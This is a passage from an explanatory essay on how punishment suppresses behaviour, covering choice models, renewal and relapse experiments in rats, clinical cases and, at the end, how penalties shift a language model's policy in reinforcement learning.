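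In the third experiment, Farley kept the shock schedules the same but increased the food on both keys, from about 60 and 30 rewards an hour to 240 and 120. All five birds' preferences for the richer key became less extreme. This fits direct suppression, because subtracting the same amount for shocks changes the preference less when there is more food. Klapes writes that competitive suppression predicts the opposite change. If the more frequent shocks were on the leaner key, as the order in which he lists the schedules suggests, the competitive formula predicts that the richer key's share stays at two-thirds, which doesn't match the results either.

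In *Punishment in human choice*, Critchfield, Paletz and colleagues (2003) tested the models with students who clicked a mouse to earn 8 cents at a time and sometimes lost 8 cents. In one experiment, five students could earn money about every 15 seconds on one option and about every 30 seconds on the other, and each option produced a loss about once a minute. These rates are in the same proportion as 40, 20, 10 and 10 in the worked example, so the predictions are again 0.75 and 0.625. The students shifted toward the richer option, and shifted further when the losses came twice as often.

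The same five students also faced losses in proportion to their gains, as in the third row of the table. Direct suppression predicts no change in preference, while competitive suppression predicts a weaker preference for the richer option. Three of the five showed no change. In two larger sets of tests, the direct model accounted for more of the variation than the competitive model in all four participants in one set and in seven of nine in the other.

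These comparisons counted a loss of 8 cents as exactly cancelling a gain of 8 cents. Klapes notes that in studies of gambling, a loss has about twice the effect of an equal gain. A model that lets the weight of losses relative to gains vary might therefore describe people better.

Preliminary results from Lie and Alsop, however, favored competitive suppression. They had students judge whether a display contained more blue or more yellow objects, rewarding correct answers and punishing errors. The task may explain the difference. With only two possible answers, a student punished for "blue" learns that "yellow" was correct, which could easily make "yellow" more attractive. A pigeon shocked for pecking one key gets no such information about the other.

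The evidence that direct suppression is the best formula is weaker than the evidence that it beats competitive suppression. Klapes and colleagues reanalyzed some of Critchfield's data in 2018 and found that the direct model did not clearly outperform a version of the matching law with no term for punishment. The losses could still have had an effect that this comparison missed, because each participant had provided few data points and the statistical method penalizes a model for extra complexity.

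Klapes then developed another model, in which PT and RT are the total rates of punishment and reward:

**log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + p(PT/RT) log[(R1/R2)(P2/P1)] + log b**

B1 and B2 are the numbers of times the animal makes each response, a and p are its sensitivities to reward and punishment, and b is any constant preference for one response. If a, p and b are all 1, response 1 has a share of about 0.72 in the worked example. If punishment is proportional to reward, the middle term is zero and the share stays at 0.67. The new model therefore changes preference in the same direction as direct suppression, but without subtracting punishment from reward.

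According to the abstract of a 2025 article, reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, a model of this type did better than both the additive (competitive) and subtractive (direct) models across thirty human data sets of 22 to 36 points each. Its Akaike weight of 0.99 strongly supports it over the other models tested. Behaviorist Book Club also reports a 2025 finding by Fontes and colleagues that direct suppression failed when schedules changed quickly. If so, the formula may describe settled preferences better than it describes how animals adjust to a change.

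### Symmetry is not permanence

In direct suppression, punishment subtracts the same kind of value that reward adds. The formula subtracts it from the response's current value, which can change as soon as punishment stops. Experiments that favor direct suppression therefore do not necessarily support Thorndike's 1913 view that punishment undoes learning.

In the worked example, direct suppression raises the share of response 1 from 0.67 to 0.75. If P1 and P2 return to zero and the animal continues to sample both responses, the share returns to 0.67 under both the direct suppression and competitive formulas, however long the punishment lasted. Neither formula has a term for past punishment, so evidence for one over the other does not show whether the effects of punishment are permanent.

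Skinner was looking for a subtraction from an accumulated store, and such a loss would remain after punishment ended. Full recovery is evidence against that kind of loss, but not against a subtraction from current value. So punishment can be symmetrical with reward and still have only temporary effects.

Suppression can also outlast a temporary subtraction if the animal has an alternative. Suppose punishment in the worked example rises to 20 for each response. Response 1 still has a value of 20, but response 2 has a value of zero, so the direct formula predicts that the animal will make only response 1. Once punishment stops, response 2 could again earn 20 rewards an hour, but the animal will not discover this unless it tries that response.

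The matching law uses the rewards an animal actually obtains. An animal that never makes response 2 obtains nothing from it, so the formula still assigns all responding to response 1 even after punishment has ended. Whiting and Mowrer's rats may have been in a similar position. The new route kept them fed, so they could avoid the old one permanently without forgetting it.

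## What punishment changes: fear, avoidance or motivation

The formulas for choice predict how an animal divides its responses under punishment, but they don't explain what the animal has learned. Theories of punishment differ on what remains after punishment and what must happen before the response can return.

| Account | What survives | What must happen for the response to return |
|---|---|---|
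| Unlearning: punishment weakens the learned response itself | Less of the original learning, perhaps none | The animal must learn the response again |
| Fear: the lever and its surroundings become frightening | The original learning | The fear must fade |
| Avoidance: the animal learns to do something that interrupts the response | The original learning, in competition with new behavior | The lever must stop being aversive, and the new behavior must weaken |
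| Motivation: the expectation of shock inhibits the hunger behind the response | The original learning, without the motivation to act on it | The expectation of shock must fade |

Punishment can eliminate a response only if the unlearning account is correct, and Estes wrote in 1967 that most theorists from Thorndike onward had rejected that account. The fear, avoidance and motivation accounts all leave the original learning in place. Which of them is correct mainly affects how long suppression should last and what should end it.

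### How avoidance could suppress a response

Suppose a hungry rat crosses its box, puts its paws on the lever, presses it and gets a shock. As in Estes's fear account, the sight of the lever and the feel of the rat's own movements become unpleasant through Pavlovian conditioning (learning that one event signals another). If the rat turns aside the next time it starts toward the lever, these sensations stop, and the relief reinforces turning aside. Over time the rat turns away earlier and more reliably, and it presses less because it is doing something else.

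O. Hobart Mowrer proposed a version of this in 1947. In a passage that Church quotes, he wrote that starting a punished act arouses fear, and that the most effective way to end the fear is to stop the act. James Dinsmoor described the same two steps in papers of 1954 and 1955 but left out fear, which he thought unnecessary. He assumed only that the sensations had become aversive and that anything that interrupted them was reinforced.

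Mowrer called punishment "passive avoidance learning". In punishment, the animal's own movements provide the warning that a buzzer or light gives in ordinary avoidance training. This idea is attractive because it explains punishment with two principles psychologists already accepted, Pavlovian conditioning and negative reinforcement in the modern sense.

Dinsmoor could not explain everything with these principles. Estes had found that shocks unrelated to pressing suppressed it about as much as shocks that followed a press. Church notes that to explain this, Dinsmoor had to suppose that the reactions to shock themselves interfered with pressing. Dinsmoor needed another explanation for experiments in which punishment made animals persist longer in acts they performed out of fear.

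### Two things to unlearn

If avoidance contributes to suppression, suppression should last longer when the animal has thoroughly learned something else to do. Solomon turned this into a prediction about how to deliver a shock.

A brief, intense shock makes a rat startle and release the lever within about a fifth of a second. The shock ends before the rat has done anything deliberate, so in Solomon's view its end reinforces no reliable avoidance response. The rat becomes afraid of the lever, but if no more shocks come, the fear fades and pressing soon returns. If the experimenter instead leaves the shock on until the rat huddles in a corner, the end of the shock reinforces huddling. The rat must then lose both its fear and its habit of huddling before it presses again.

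Solomon had reason to think that a startle would not serve as well as huddling. Dogs took about 200 to 600 trials to learn to lift a forepaw consistently to avoid a shock, but many learned to avoid one by crossing a shuttlebox within 5 to 15 trials. The shock itself produced the paw lift as a reflex within about a third of a second, whereas crossing the box was slower and more deliberate. Solomon and Turner found the same difference in people, who quickly learned to avoid a shock by moving a knob but often failed to learn to avoid it by twitching a toe.

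He offered the prediction as speculation and urged others to test it. A simple comparison of the two procedures would be misleading, because a rat that has to reach a corner also gets a longer shock and may just be more afraid. A better test would give both groups shocks of the same length but let only one group end them by huddling.

The two kinds of unlearning are also linked. Huddling keeps the rat away from the lever, so it might prolong suppression mainly by preserving the fear. Estes, who disagreed with Solomon about much of this, also thought avoidance learning contributed mainly by delaying or preventing recovery in this way.

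Solomon made a related prediction about rats that run down an alley to food and get a shock near the end. In the usual experiment, the rat does not have to do anything in particular to end the shock, and afterwards it hesitates, makes partial approaches and eventually resumes running. Solomon proposed leaving the shock on until the rat had run all the way back to the start, so that it learned to retreat as thoroughly as it had learned to approach. He expected recovery to be nearly all-or-none. The rat would stay at the start, and its running would seem permanently suppressed, until its fear had faded enough for it to run the whole way to the food.

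### Estes's objections

Estes had once used avoidance learning to explain his slowest recoveries, but by 1967 he doubted that it was the usual cause of suppression. He argued that a sufficiently strong shock suppresses a response very reliably, but that in many situations experimenters have great difficulty teaching animals to avoid similar shocks. Avoidance learning also rarely develops as fast as suppression. By Solomon's figures, even dogs in a shuttlebox commonly needed 5 to 15 trials to learn avoidance, while Lichtenstein's dogs stopped eating after fewer than two shocks on average.

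A defender of the avoidance account could reply that the comparison is unfair. Avoidance experiments require a particular act, such as crossing a box, but a punished rat can avoid the shock by doing anything except pressing, which ought to be easier to learn. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, since almost any behavior would then count as the avoidance response. Dunham quotes Schuster and Rachlin's 1968 complaint that both the avoidance response and the relief that reinforces it are unobserved, so "how can it be disproved?" In *Escape, avoidance, punishment*, Dinsmoor (1977) answered criticisms of the avoidance account and cited newer data in its support.

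Estes was just as critical of his own 1944 theory, which did not explain how fear stops a rat from pressing. He had privately assumed that fear works as a distraction. It produces bodily sensations that were absent when the rat learned to press, so the rat presses less, as it might in unfamiliar surroundings. But a distraction has its greatest effect the first time and then wears off, while the effect of punishment usually grows with repetition. A signal for shock also makes animals respond more if they are responding to avoid shock. Estes thought extra assumptions could reconcile this with the distraction idea, but he preferred to look for a better explanation.

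### What punished animals do instead

Dunham tried to measure the alternative behavior that earlier theorists had only inferred. His group put nine gerbils in a box for half an hour a day with food, water and a strip of adding-machine paper, which gerbils readily shred. Shredding, eating and drinking filled about 25 of the 30 minutes. The researchers then punished three gerbils for shredding, three for eating and three for drinking. Each gerbil received a 0.2-milliampere shock when it began the punished activity and another every two seconds until it stopped. The gerbils reacted by biting the bars of the floor, so the researchers began timing that too.

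Every gerbil did less of whatever it was punished for, and in each gerbil only one other activity rose above its earlier level. Paper shredding increased in the gerbils punished for eating, and bar biting increased in those punished for shredding. Among those punished for drinking, shredding increased in two and bar biting in one. The punished activity fell quickly, but the other activity increased slowly, after an initial disruption, so the increase cannot have caused the earlier drop.

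Results were similar in two rats that could drink freely and press a lever for food. The researchers punished first one activity and then the other. The punished activity fell at once, while the unpunished one was disrupted at first, then recovered and usually rose above its earlier level.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that punished animals stop because a new activity crowds out the old one. They are weaker evidence against Dinsmoor's version, in which a rat may only have to pause or turn aside, because Dunham did not time pauses or turns. He also had no record of bar-biting for four of the nine gerbils in the first punishment session, when a fast-acting alternative would have mattered most. Even a larger increase in shredding would not have proved the avoidance account, because a gerbil that stops eating has more time for everything else.

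Dunham thought psychologists should give up the assumption that alternative behavior causes suppression. He proposed that punishment inhibits the response that best predicts a shock and strengthens the response that best predicts its absence. On this view, the increase in alternative behavior is another effect of punishment, not the cause of the suppression.

### Learning without motivation

Estes suggested that punishment removes the motivational support for a response but leaves the learned connection intact. In his revised theory, a rat presses a lever only when the sight of it coincides with an input from a motivational system such as hunger, which he called an amplifier. Hunger supplies amplifiers at a steady rate, and cues for food temporarily raise that rate. Pain activates an opposing system, which supports fleeing and attacking and inhibits hunger's input. After some punished presses,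 the cues that come just before a press activate this opposing system, so the rat no longer has enough motivation to press, even though it still has the learned connection between the lever and pressing.

Pressing can therefore stop without any competing movement. The theory also explains why a signal for shock reduces pressing for food but increases running from shock. Pressing depends on hunger, which the signal inhibits, while running depends on the system that the signal activates.

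It could also help explain why Lichtenstein's dogs stopped eating so quickly, because a taste that signals shock would inhibit hunger, the motivation that eating depends on.

Estes worked out what this implies for recovery when food has stopped. For an animal tested in separate trials, such as runs down an alley, he used a simple formula:

**Probability of a punished response = probability without punishment × (1 − a)**

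Here *a* is the strength of the animal's expectation of shock, from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to invented numbers. All the rats are in extinction, so even the unpunished rat responds less and less.

| Trials since the last shock | No punishment | Expectation of shock fades quickly | Expectation of shock fades slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 (a = 0.9) | 0.06 (a = 0.9) |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 (a = 0.4) | 0.10 (a = 0.8) |
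| 20 | 0.40 | 0.36 (a = 0.1) | 0.12 (a = 0.7) |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 (a = 0) | 0.12 (a = 0.6) |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 (a = 0) | 0.10 (a = 0.5) |

If the expectation of shock fades quickly, the rat's responding returns to the unpunished level within thirty trials. If it fades slowly, responding barely recovers, and extinction may have left little response to recover by the time the rat stops expecting a shock. An experimenter could then easily conclude that punishment had eliminated the response, even though the shock does not erase any of it in this formula.

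Under the formula, a punished animal can never respond more than an unpunished one, because 1 − a cannot be more than 1. But a rat that is free to press at any time can. It stops expecting shock or food only by pressing without getting it, so it keeps both expectations while it isn't pressing. Recovery therefore starts later, but when it comes, the rat still expects food more than unpunished rats do and may press faster than they do for a while. Estes predicted that recovery could come early and overshoot substantially after mild shock, but could come so late after intense shock that no overshoot would ever appear.

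He also expected recovery to be slower after intermittent shock, because intermittent shock makes the expectation of shock more persistent. Recovery would be faster, he predicted, if the animal's earlier training had made the response resistant to extinction. His recovery curves came from calculations and from computer simulations of 100 animals per group, so they illustrate the theory but do not test it.

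Figueira's 2015 experiment is hard to explain with Estes's theory. The punished rats kept falling further behind despite dozens of presses without a shock, and according to the theory each of those presses should have weakened their expectation of a shock. The theory can explain this by assuming that the expectation faded very slowly, but unless someone measures the expectation separately, the same kind of assumption could explain almost any speed of recovery.

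Dunham raised a different objection. If punishment inhibits positive motivation in general, gerbils punished for eating should have drunk less too, but they drank their usual amount. The objection is fair if the inhibition lasts for the whole session, but in Estes's theory particular cues activate the opposing system. A gerbil could therefore lose its motivation as it approaches the food and regain it on the way to the water.

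### Learning which response brings the shock

Later researchers have tried to separate fear of a place or signal from the knowledge that a particular response causes a shock. According to a 2018 review by Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, fear is usually greatest in the early sessions, when rats may freeze and press even a safe lever less, but as training continues, the fear fades and the suppression of the punished response grows. Estes punished his rats only briefly in the experiments where they recovered, so he may have seen mostly recovery from fear.

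Some of the evidence that these are different kinds of learning comes from blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light signals shock, and the experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before each shock. The rat learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the shock. Likewise, a cue that pressing will bring shock blocks learning about a second cue of that kind. But it does not block learning about a signal for shocks that come regardless of pressing, nor does such a signal block learning about a cue that pressing will bring shock. Apparently what a rat learns about a shock depends on whether its own behavior produces the shock.

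The review also contains evidence against Mowrer's view that punishment and active avoidance involve the same learning. Benzodiazepines, a class of anti-anxiety drugs, make animals respond more under punishment, at doses that don't affect unpunished responding. If the learning were the same, these drugs should also impair active avoidance, but they help animals learn it. Damage to the septum and hippocampus likewise weakens suppression by punishment and often improves active avoidance. This evidence is not conclusive, because an animal that freezes less will run to safety more easily, whatever it has learned.

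Fear and punishment depend on some of the same parts of the brain. One is the basolateral amygdala, part of a deep brain structure involved in emotional learning. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, recorded its activity in 14 male rats as they learned about punishment. Two levers appeared in turn, five minutes at a time, and pressing either one produced food about every thirty seconds. During six further sessions, every tenth press on one lever also brought a 0.4-milliampere shock. Other rats filmed in the same task froze very little, so freezing probably did not cause the suppression of lever pressing.

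Amygdala activity dipped when the rats pressed either lever, both before punishment and in the first session with shocks. By the last two sessions, it rose around presses on the punished lever, much as it did in response to the shock, but still dipped around presses on the safe lever. Ten of the rats then had a ten-minute test with both levers and no shocks. They still preferred the safe lever, and activity still rose when they pressed the punished one. Their learning about the punished lever evidently outlasted the shocks, but the test was too short to show for how long.

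The change from a dip to a rise does not establish that punishment overwrote what the rats knew about getting food from that lever. The recordings combine the activity of many cells, and the learning about food could remain in some of them or in another part of the brain.

The researchers also gave nine rats midazolam, a benzodiazepine, fifteen minutes before further punishment sessions. At the lower of two doses, the rats pressed the punished lever more, while their pressing on the safe lever did not reliably change. Amygdala activity around punished presses partly returned to its original pattern, but the response to the shock stayed the same. Across all the drug tests, the closer a rat's amygdala activity was to the original pattern, the less its pressing was suppressed. The higher dose did not reliably increase punished pressing, perhaps because it sedated some of the rats.

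An injection cannot teach a rat to press a lever, so punishment must have been suppressing some pressing that the rats had already learned. But this does not mean that the shocks had left the original learning intact, because the punished lever still produced food and the rats had never entirely stopped pressing it, so they had been practicing throughout. The change in the amygdala also may not have caused the rats to press more. Midazolam acts throughout the brain, and the amygdala may only have reflected a change that began elsewhere.

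## Return of punished behavior in a different setting

The fear, avoidance and motivation accounts hold that punishment leaves the original learning intact. If they are right, and punishment suppresses a response mainly through cues in the place where the animal was punished, the response should return when those cues are gone.

### Running again in a different alley

Neal Miller began testing this idea in the 1940s as an experimental version of displacement, Freud's term for redirecting an impulse toward a safer target. For example, a man who is afraid to shout at his boss goes home and shouts at his family.

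Miller explained displacement with two tendencies, one to approach and one to avoid. An animal that has learned either tendency in one place will also show it in similar places, though more weakly. Miller proposed that avoidance weakens faster than approach as the new place becomes less like the old one. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for a rat that earned food in an alley and was then shocked there.

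| Test alley | Tendency to approach | Tendency to avoid | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original alley | 60 | 80 | Stays away from the food |
| A fairly similar alley | 55 | 60 | Stays away, but only just |
| A very different alley | 50 | 40 | Runs to the food |

In 1952 Miller and Doris Kraeling trained hungry rats to run down an alley to food, then shocked them at the food until they stopped running. They then tested some rats in the same alley and others in alleys that looked different. The less the test alley resembled the original, the more rats went all the way to the end.

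The rats had learned to run before they learned to be afraid, and older habits may carry over more easily to new places. Edward Murray and Miller ran another experiment that year in which the two habits were equally old, and avoidance still weakened faster.

These results suggest but do not prove that the rats could still use what they had learned about running to food. A rat that remembered nothing about food might also reach the end of an unfamiliar alley by exploring it. A better test would return the rat to a place it already knows.

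### Rewarded in one box, punished in another

In renewal experiments, researchers reward a rat's lever presses in box A, then punish them in box B. If the rat later presses more in A than in B, with no food or shock in either, psychologists call this ABA renewal, after the order of the boxes.

The return to A changes two things at once, because the rat leaves the place where it was punished and goes back to the place where it was rewarded. An ABC test separates these changes by testing the rat in a third box, C, where pressing has never produced food or shocks. If pressing returns there too, leaving the place of punishment is enough to bring it back. Miller and Kraeling used an AAB order, with reward and punishment in one alley and the test in another.

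Bouton and Schepers (2014), in *Renewal after the punishment of free operant behavior*, tested ABA and ABC renewal in rats. In box B, presses continued to earn food but occasionally also brought a brief foot shock. The rats stopped pressing completely in B, but pressed again when they returned to A. In a second experiment, they pressed more in a new box, C, than in B.

No food was available during the tests, so the rats were not relearning the response. They also pressed in C, where they had never been rewarded, so some of what they had learned in A must have survived punishment.

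### Fear of the box or of the response

The simplest explanation of renewal is that the rats feared box B. If so, they would stop pressing in B and start again anywhere else, even if they had not learned that pressing caused the shocks.

Bouton and Schepers gave yoked rats as many shocks in box B as the punished rats received, but the yoked rats were shocked whether or not they pressed. They kept pressing there, so fear of the box cannot by itself explain why the punished rats stopped.

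In a later experiment, researchers from the same laboratory trained 32 male rats for six days in box A, where a press earned food about every thirty seconds. Box B had a different smell, floor and wall pattern, and the researchers varied which box served as A. Over the next four days, twelve rats could earn food by pressing in B, but about every ninety seconds a press also brought a half-second, 0.5-milliampere shock. Twelve yoked rats earned food in the same way and received the same shocks regardless of their behavior. The remaining eight received neither food nor shock in B.

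The yoked rats pressed less when the shocks began, but by the fourth day they were pressing about as much as at the end of training. In the ten-minute tests, they pressed equally often in both boxes, while the punished rats pressed more in box A.

Church's objection to yoked controls applies less to this experiment. In his example, the more sensitive yoked rats stop pressing and the hardier ones continue, so the yoked group's average should still fall. In this experiment, the average returned to its old level. The gradual return may also help explain why Estes found shocks unrelated to pressing so effective. He gave them for only ten minutes, and they were described as severe, whereas these rats had four days to get used to milder shocks.

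Even with the yoked control, the boxes still differ, because a punished rat has been shocked in B but has only ever been rewarded for pressing in A. A third experiment by Bouton and Schepers removed this difference by using two responses, a lever press and a chain pull. The rats earned food for one response in A and for the other in B. The experimenters then punished each response in the opposite box.

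| Response | Rewarded in | Punished in | Returned in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | A |
| Second | B | A | B |

The rats had now been rewarded and punished in both boxes, yet each response returned in the box where it had not been punished. Fear of a box alone should have suppressed both responses there, so this is strong evidence that the rats had learned to hold back a particular response in a particular place.

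These rats, like Dunham's gerbils, which drank as usual when punished for eating, are evidence against the idea that punishment inhibits motivation in general. Estes proposed that the inhibition comes from particular cues. If so, the box must affect which of those cues the rat fears, because the rat presses a lever in one box and avoids the same kind of lever in the other.

### Alcohol and cocaine

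Most researchers who study relapse in animals have used extinction to stop the animals from taking a drug. But people usually give up a drug while they can still get it, often because it is harming their health, work or family. In 2013, Nathan Marchant and colleagues therefore adapted the renewal procedure to use punishment. The drug remained available in box B, but taking it could now lead to a shock.

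*Reduced alcohol-seeking in male offspring of sires exposed to alcohol self-administration* uses a similar procedure. Rats pressed a lever for a small amount of alcohol, which came with a two-second light. In B, a random half of the rewarded presses also brought a half-second shock. The researchers raised the shock by 0.2 milliamperes per session, up to 0.7 milliamperes for rats that kept pressing. In the tests, pressing still turned on the light but brought neither alcohol nor shock.

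The light complicates the measurement, because a rat may press for a light that has accompanied alcohol. But the light was available during testing in both boxes, so it cannot easily explain why rats press more in one box than in the other.

Marchant's group found that rats stopped taking alcohol in setting B and sought it again when they returned to setting A. According to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, random shocks in setting B that did not depend on pressing had no effect on how much alcohol the rats took. Other researchers found the same with cocaine, using yoked rats. These experiments extend the result from hungry rats to rats seeking drugs, though many of the alcohol studies used rats bred to prefer alcohol.

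Marchant, Rabei and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Role of Lateral Hypothalamus in Context-Induced Relapse to Alcohol Seeking*, then tested whether renewal depends on the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region involved in hunger and reward. They temporarily silenced it in ten rats and gave eight others an inactive injection. The first group sought less alcohol in A. Silencing the region also reduces renewal after extinction, so the two kinds of relapse seem to depend partly on the same system.

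Silencing the basolateral amygdala, where the recordings described earlier had shown changes in activity around punished presses, had a different effect. It reduced cocaine seeking in A in rats whose seeking had undergone extinction in B, but increased seeking in both boxes in rats that had been punished in B.

This difference suggests that punishment was still suppressing the rats' pressing somewhat in A. If so, changing the setting removes only part of the effect of punishment, and the amount of pressing in A may understate how much of the original learning survived.

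*Alcohol Seeking Under Risk of Punishment Is Associated With Activation of Cortical and Subcortical Brain Regions* goes further and states that punishment "does not impact original associations". Renewal does not support so strong a claim. A rat that presses half as often in context A as it did before punishment has kept some of its learning, but punishment may have weakened the rest. Because the tests provide no reward, pressing would fall below its old level even without punishment, so it is hard to say how much of the fall punishment caused.

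### Renewal after extinction

A punished response and an extinguished one return in much the same way. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press for food, then stopped the food in a different box. Pressing clearly returned when the rats went back to the original box. It also returned in a new box after training and extinction in the same box, the order Miller and Kraeling had used with shock.

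Rats given more training in context A show stronger renewal both when tested back in A (ABA) and when tested in a third context (ABC), according to *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal* (2011). Experimenters who train rats only briefly could therefore miss renewal that would appear after more training.

In the experiment with 32 rats, eight underwent extinction in B instead of punishment. Extinction reduced pressing faster at first, but punishment reduced it further in later sessions. In the tests, pressing returned by similar amounts in the two groups, and their rates did not differ reliably in either box.

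With eight and twelve rats, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. But if punishment had weakened the original learning much more than extinction did, the punished rats should have pressed noticeably less in A. The greater suppression at the end of the B phase was not followed by less renewal.

The shocks in this experiment were 0.5 milliamperes, well below the strongest that Solomon described. The alcohol studies used up to about 0.7 milliamperes and often increased the shock in steps. Miller's alley experiments suggest that increasing shock this way makes it less effective. Renewal therefore proves that learning survived moderate punishment in these animals, but not that it survives punishment of every intensity. Boe and Church and Storms and colleagues punished and tested their rats in the same box, so their experiments don't show whether the response would have returned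 somewhere else.

### The passage of time

Responses can also return in the same box after a delay, an effect psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Mark Bouton, whose laboratory ran many of the renewal experiments, treats it as another form of renewal. The animal learned at one time that pressing no longer works (in extinction) or brings a shock (in punishment), and a later time is in some ways a different setting.

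Researchers in his laboratory trained sixteen rats in a single box, then gave half of them four days of punishment and the other half four days of extinction. After a week in their home cages, the rats returned to the box with no food or shock available. They pressed more in the first minute than in the last minute of the final session before the break, and the increase was similar in both groups.

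The week's delay may not account for all of this increase. Rats often respond more at the start of a session than at the end, so a rat tested the next day might have shown some of the same increase. The punished rats also went from a session with food and shock to one with neither, while the extinguished rats got no food in either session. The researchers acknowledged that they could not match the groups on this change.

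A longer delay had a larger effect in rats that had stopped taking alcohol because of shocks. After thirty days, they sought alcohol more than they had soon after punishment, even in the box where they had been shocked. The behavior recovered without a return to A, but the fading effect of punishment may not be the only cause. Rats that have never been punished often seek a drug more after several weeks without it, so the punished rats may have wanted alcohol more while fearing the shock just as much.

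### Bringing back the reward

A punished response might also return when the animal encounters the reward again. A rat given a few free pellets after extinction often resumes pressing the lever, apparently because pellets are part of the situation in which pressing used to produce food. Experimenters call this reinstatement.

In 2020, Rey and colleagues tested whether free pellets would increase responding in rats after omission training, a form of punishment in which pressing cancels food that would otherwise arrive. The pellets increased responding more after extinction than after omission training. One explanation is that the rats in omission training kept receiving food while they learned not to press, so food was part of the situation in which they held back. The same should be true of a rat that is shocked while it still earns pellets, although omission involves no painful event and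 may work differently.

Bouton's laboratory tested retraining directly with another sixteen rats. After four days of punishment or extinction, all the rats had three half-hour sessions in which pressing again earned food and brought no shocks. The researchers compared each group's progress in these sessions with its progress in the first three sessions of training.

The extinguished rats relearned much faster than they had first learned, while the punished rats pressed at about the same rate as in their original training. Taken alone, the punished rats' result would look like good evidence that punishment had eliminated the response, since they seem to have gained nothing from six days of earlier training.

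But rats given almost the same training and punishment had shown renewal, so the original learning probably remained. In retraining, the punished rats' old knowledge that pressing earned food would have helped them relearn, while their newer reluctance to press when food was available would have slowed them. If these effects were about equal, the rats would relearn at the original speed. The researchers preferred this explanation and pointed out that the return of food is a large change for a rat that has undergone extinction but a small one for a rat that was punished while earning food.

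Leftover fear of the shock could also have slowed the rats. Whatever the cause, punishment can have a practical advantage over extinction even when renewal is equal after both. A person who returns to a bar and has a drink may relapse more slowly if he learned to refuse drinks while they were available, though experiments on rats pressing for pellets are only weak evidence for this.

Punished behavior may also return when an alternative stops being rewarded, which is called resurgence. For example, a rat that has switched to a second lever may go back to the first if the second stops producing food. Okouchi (2015), in *Resurgence of two-response sequences punished by point-loss response cost in humans*, studied this with students who had lost points for touching certain squares, and notes that earlier tests of resurgence after punishment had mixed results. If a rat doesn't go back to the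 first lever, the result is hard to interpret, because the rat may still expect a shock there and prefer to do nothing.

### Self-injury and the people in the room

Some children with severe developmental disabilities hit their heads, bite themselves or otherwise injure themselves badly enough to need restraint. In 1969 Ivar Lovaas and James Simmons reported a study of three such children. The self-injury declined gradually over several days when the children were left alone and nobody responded to it. When the researchers gave them a painful shock for hurting themselves, the children stopped almost at once.

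The children stopped injuring themselves in the rooms where they had been shocked and with the adults who had shocked them, but they continued elsewhere and with other people. Self-injury also returned when the researchers stopped using shock.

This resembles renewal, but it is weaker evidence that the old learning survived. A renewal test withholds the reward in every setting, while a child who hits himself in a room where he isn't punished may still be rewarded with comfort or attention. He may simply have learned which adults give shocks. Either way, treatment by one therapist in one room is likely to leave him injuring himself everywhere else.

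A change of setting does not always bring the behavior back. In 1969 Peter Lang and Barbara Melamed described a nine-month-old boy in hospital whose repeated vomiting had become life-threatening. They gave him brief shocks to the leg when he began to vomit, and within a few sessions he had nearly stopped. He went home, where the vomiting had begun, and was still healthy a year later.

If the shocks had only suppressed the vomiting in the hospital, his return home should have been a good opportunity for renewal. But a baby changes a great deal in a year, and he might have outgrown the habit without treatment. His parents may also have responded to him differently after he nearly died. With a single child and no comparison case, it is impossible to know how much of the year's improvement the shocks caused. The same problem applies to the boy whose parents punished him for stealing and setting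 fires, and who had not relapsed eleven months later.

Dorothea Lerman and Christina Vorndran reviewed the wider evidence in *On the Status of Knowledge for Using Punishment* (2002). They found that some treatments remained effective for long periods while others lost their effect. They concluded that clinicians needed more research, including on how to withdraw punishment successfully once it had worked.

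Clinical reports often don't describe what happens after punishment is withdrawn, which is the evidence needed to tell whether its effect is permanent. If staff continue to punish each episode of self-injury, a follow-up of several years measures only how well punishment works while it continues. To find out whether the behavior would return without it, they would have to stop the treatment and wait, and few clinicians would want to do that with someone who might blind himself or fracture his skull.

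## How penalties change a policy, and which settings match intensity, immediacy and consistency

Researchers can find out whether a behavior returns much more easily in a language model than in an animal. They can stop the penalties, copy the model and test each copy differently, without hurting anyone. The learning is also easier to study, because training changes a known set of numbers by a known formula.

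A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and picks one at random using those probabilities. These probabilities are its policy, and they depend on the model's parameters, which are often billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a checker scores them, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

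### The update

The basic rule, called the policy gradient, is:

**Change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the output's log probability**

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes the output more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative advantage moves them the opposite way, and the learning rate scales the step.

The simplest policy has two actions and one parameter, the logit θ. The probability of the first action is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of −4.6 gives 0.01. When the policy takes the first action, the gradient of log p is 1 − p. With a learning rate of 0.1, an advantage of −1 lowers the logit by 0.05 at p = 0.5 but by only 0.001 at p = 0.99, so a single penalty hardly affects an action that the policy nearly always takes.

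An action with probability p is penalized only when it occurs, so the average push on its logit is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1. When the action is rare, each penalty has almost its full effect, but there are few penalties. The probability never reaches exactly zero, because the logit would have to be infinitely negative. Penalties in this policy therefore only make an action rarer, though an action that occurs once in a trillion outputs is gone for practical purposes.

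### Training on wrong answers only

Penalties alone can improve a model considerably. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use "negative reinforcement" in the older sense of penalizing an output. They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The models wrote eight answers to each problem, and a checker gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version of the training updated the parameters using only the wrong answers, and another used only the right ones. They also trained with PPO and GRPO, two common methods that learn from both.

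They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems where at least one of k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve in 256 attempts. The results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also cover two more sets of contest problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

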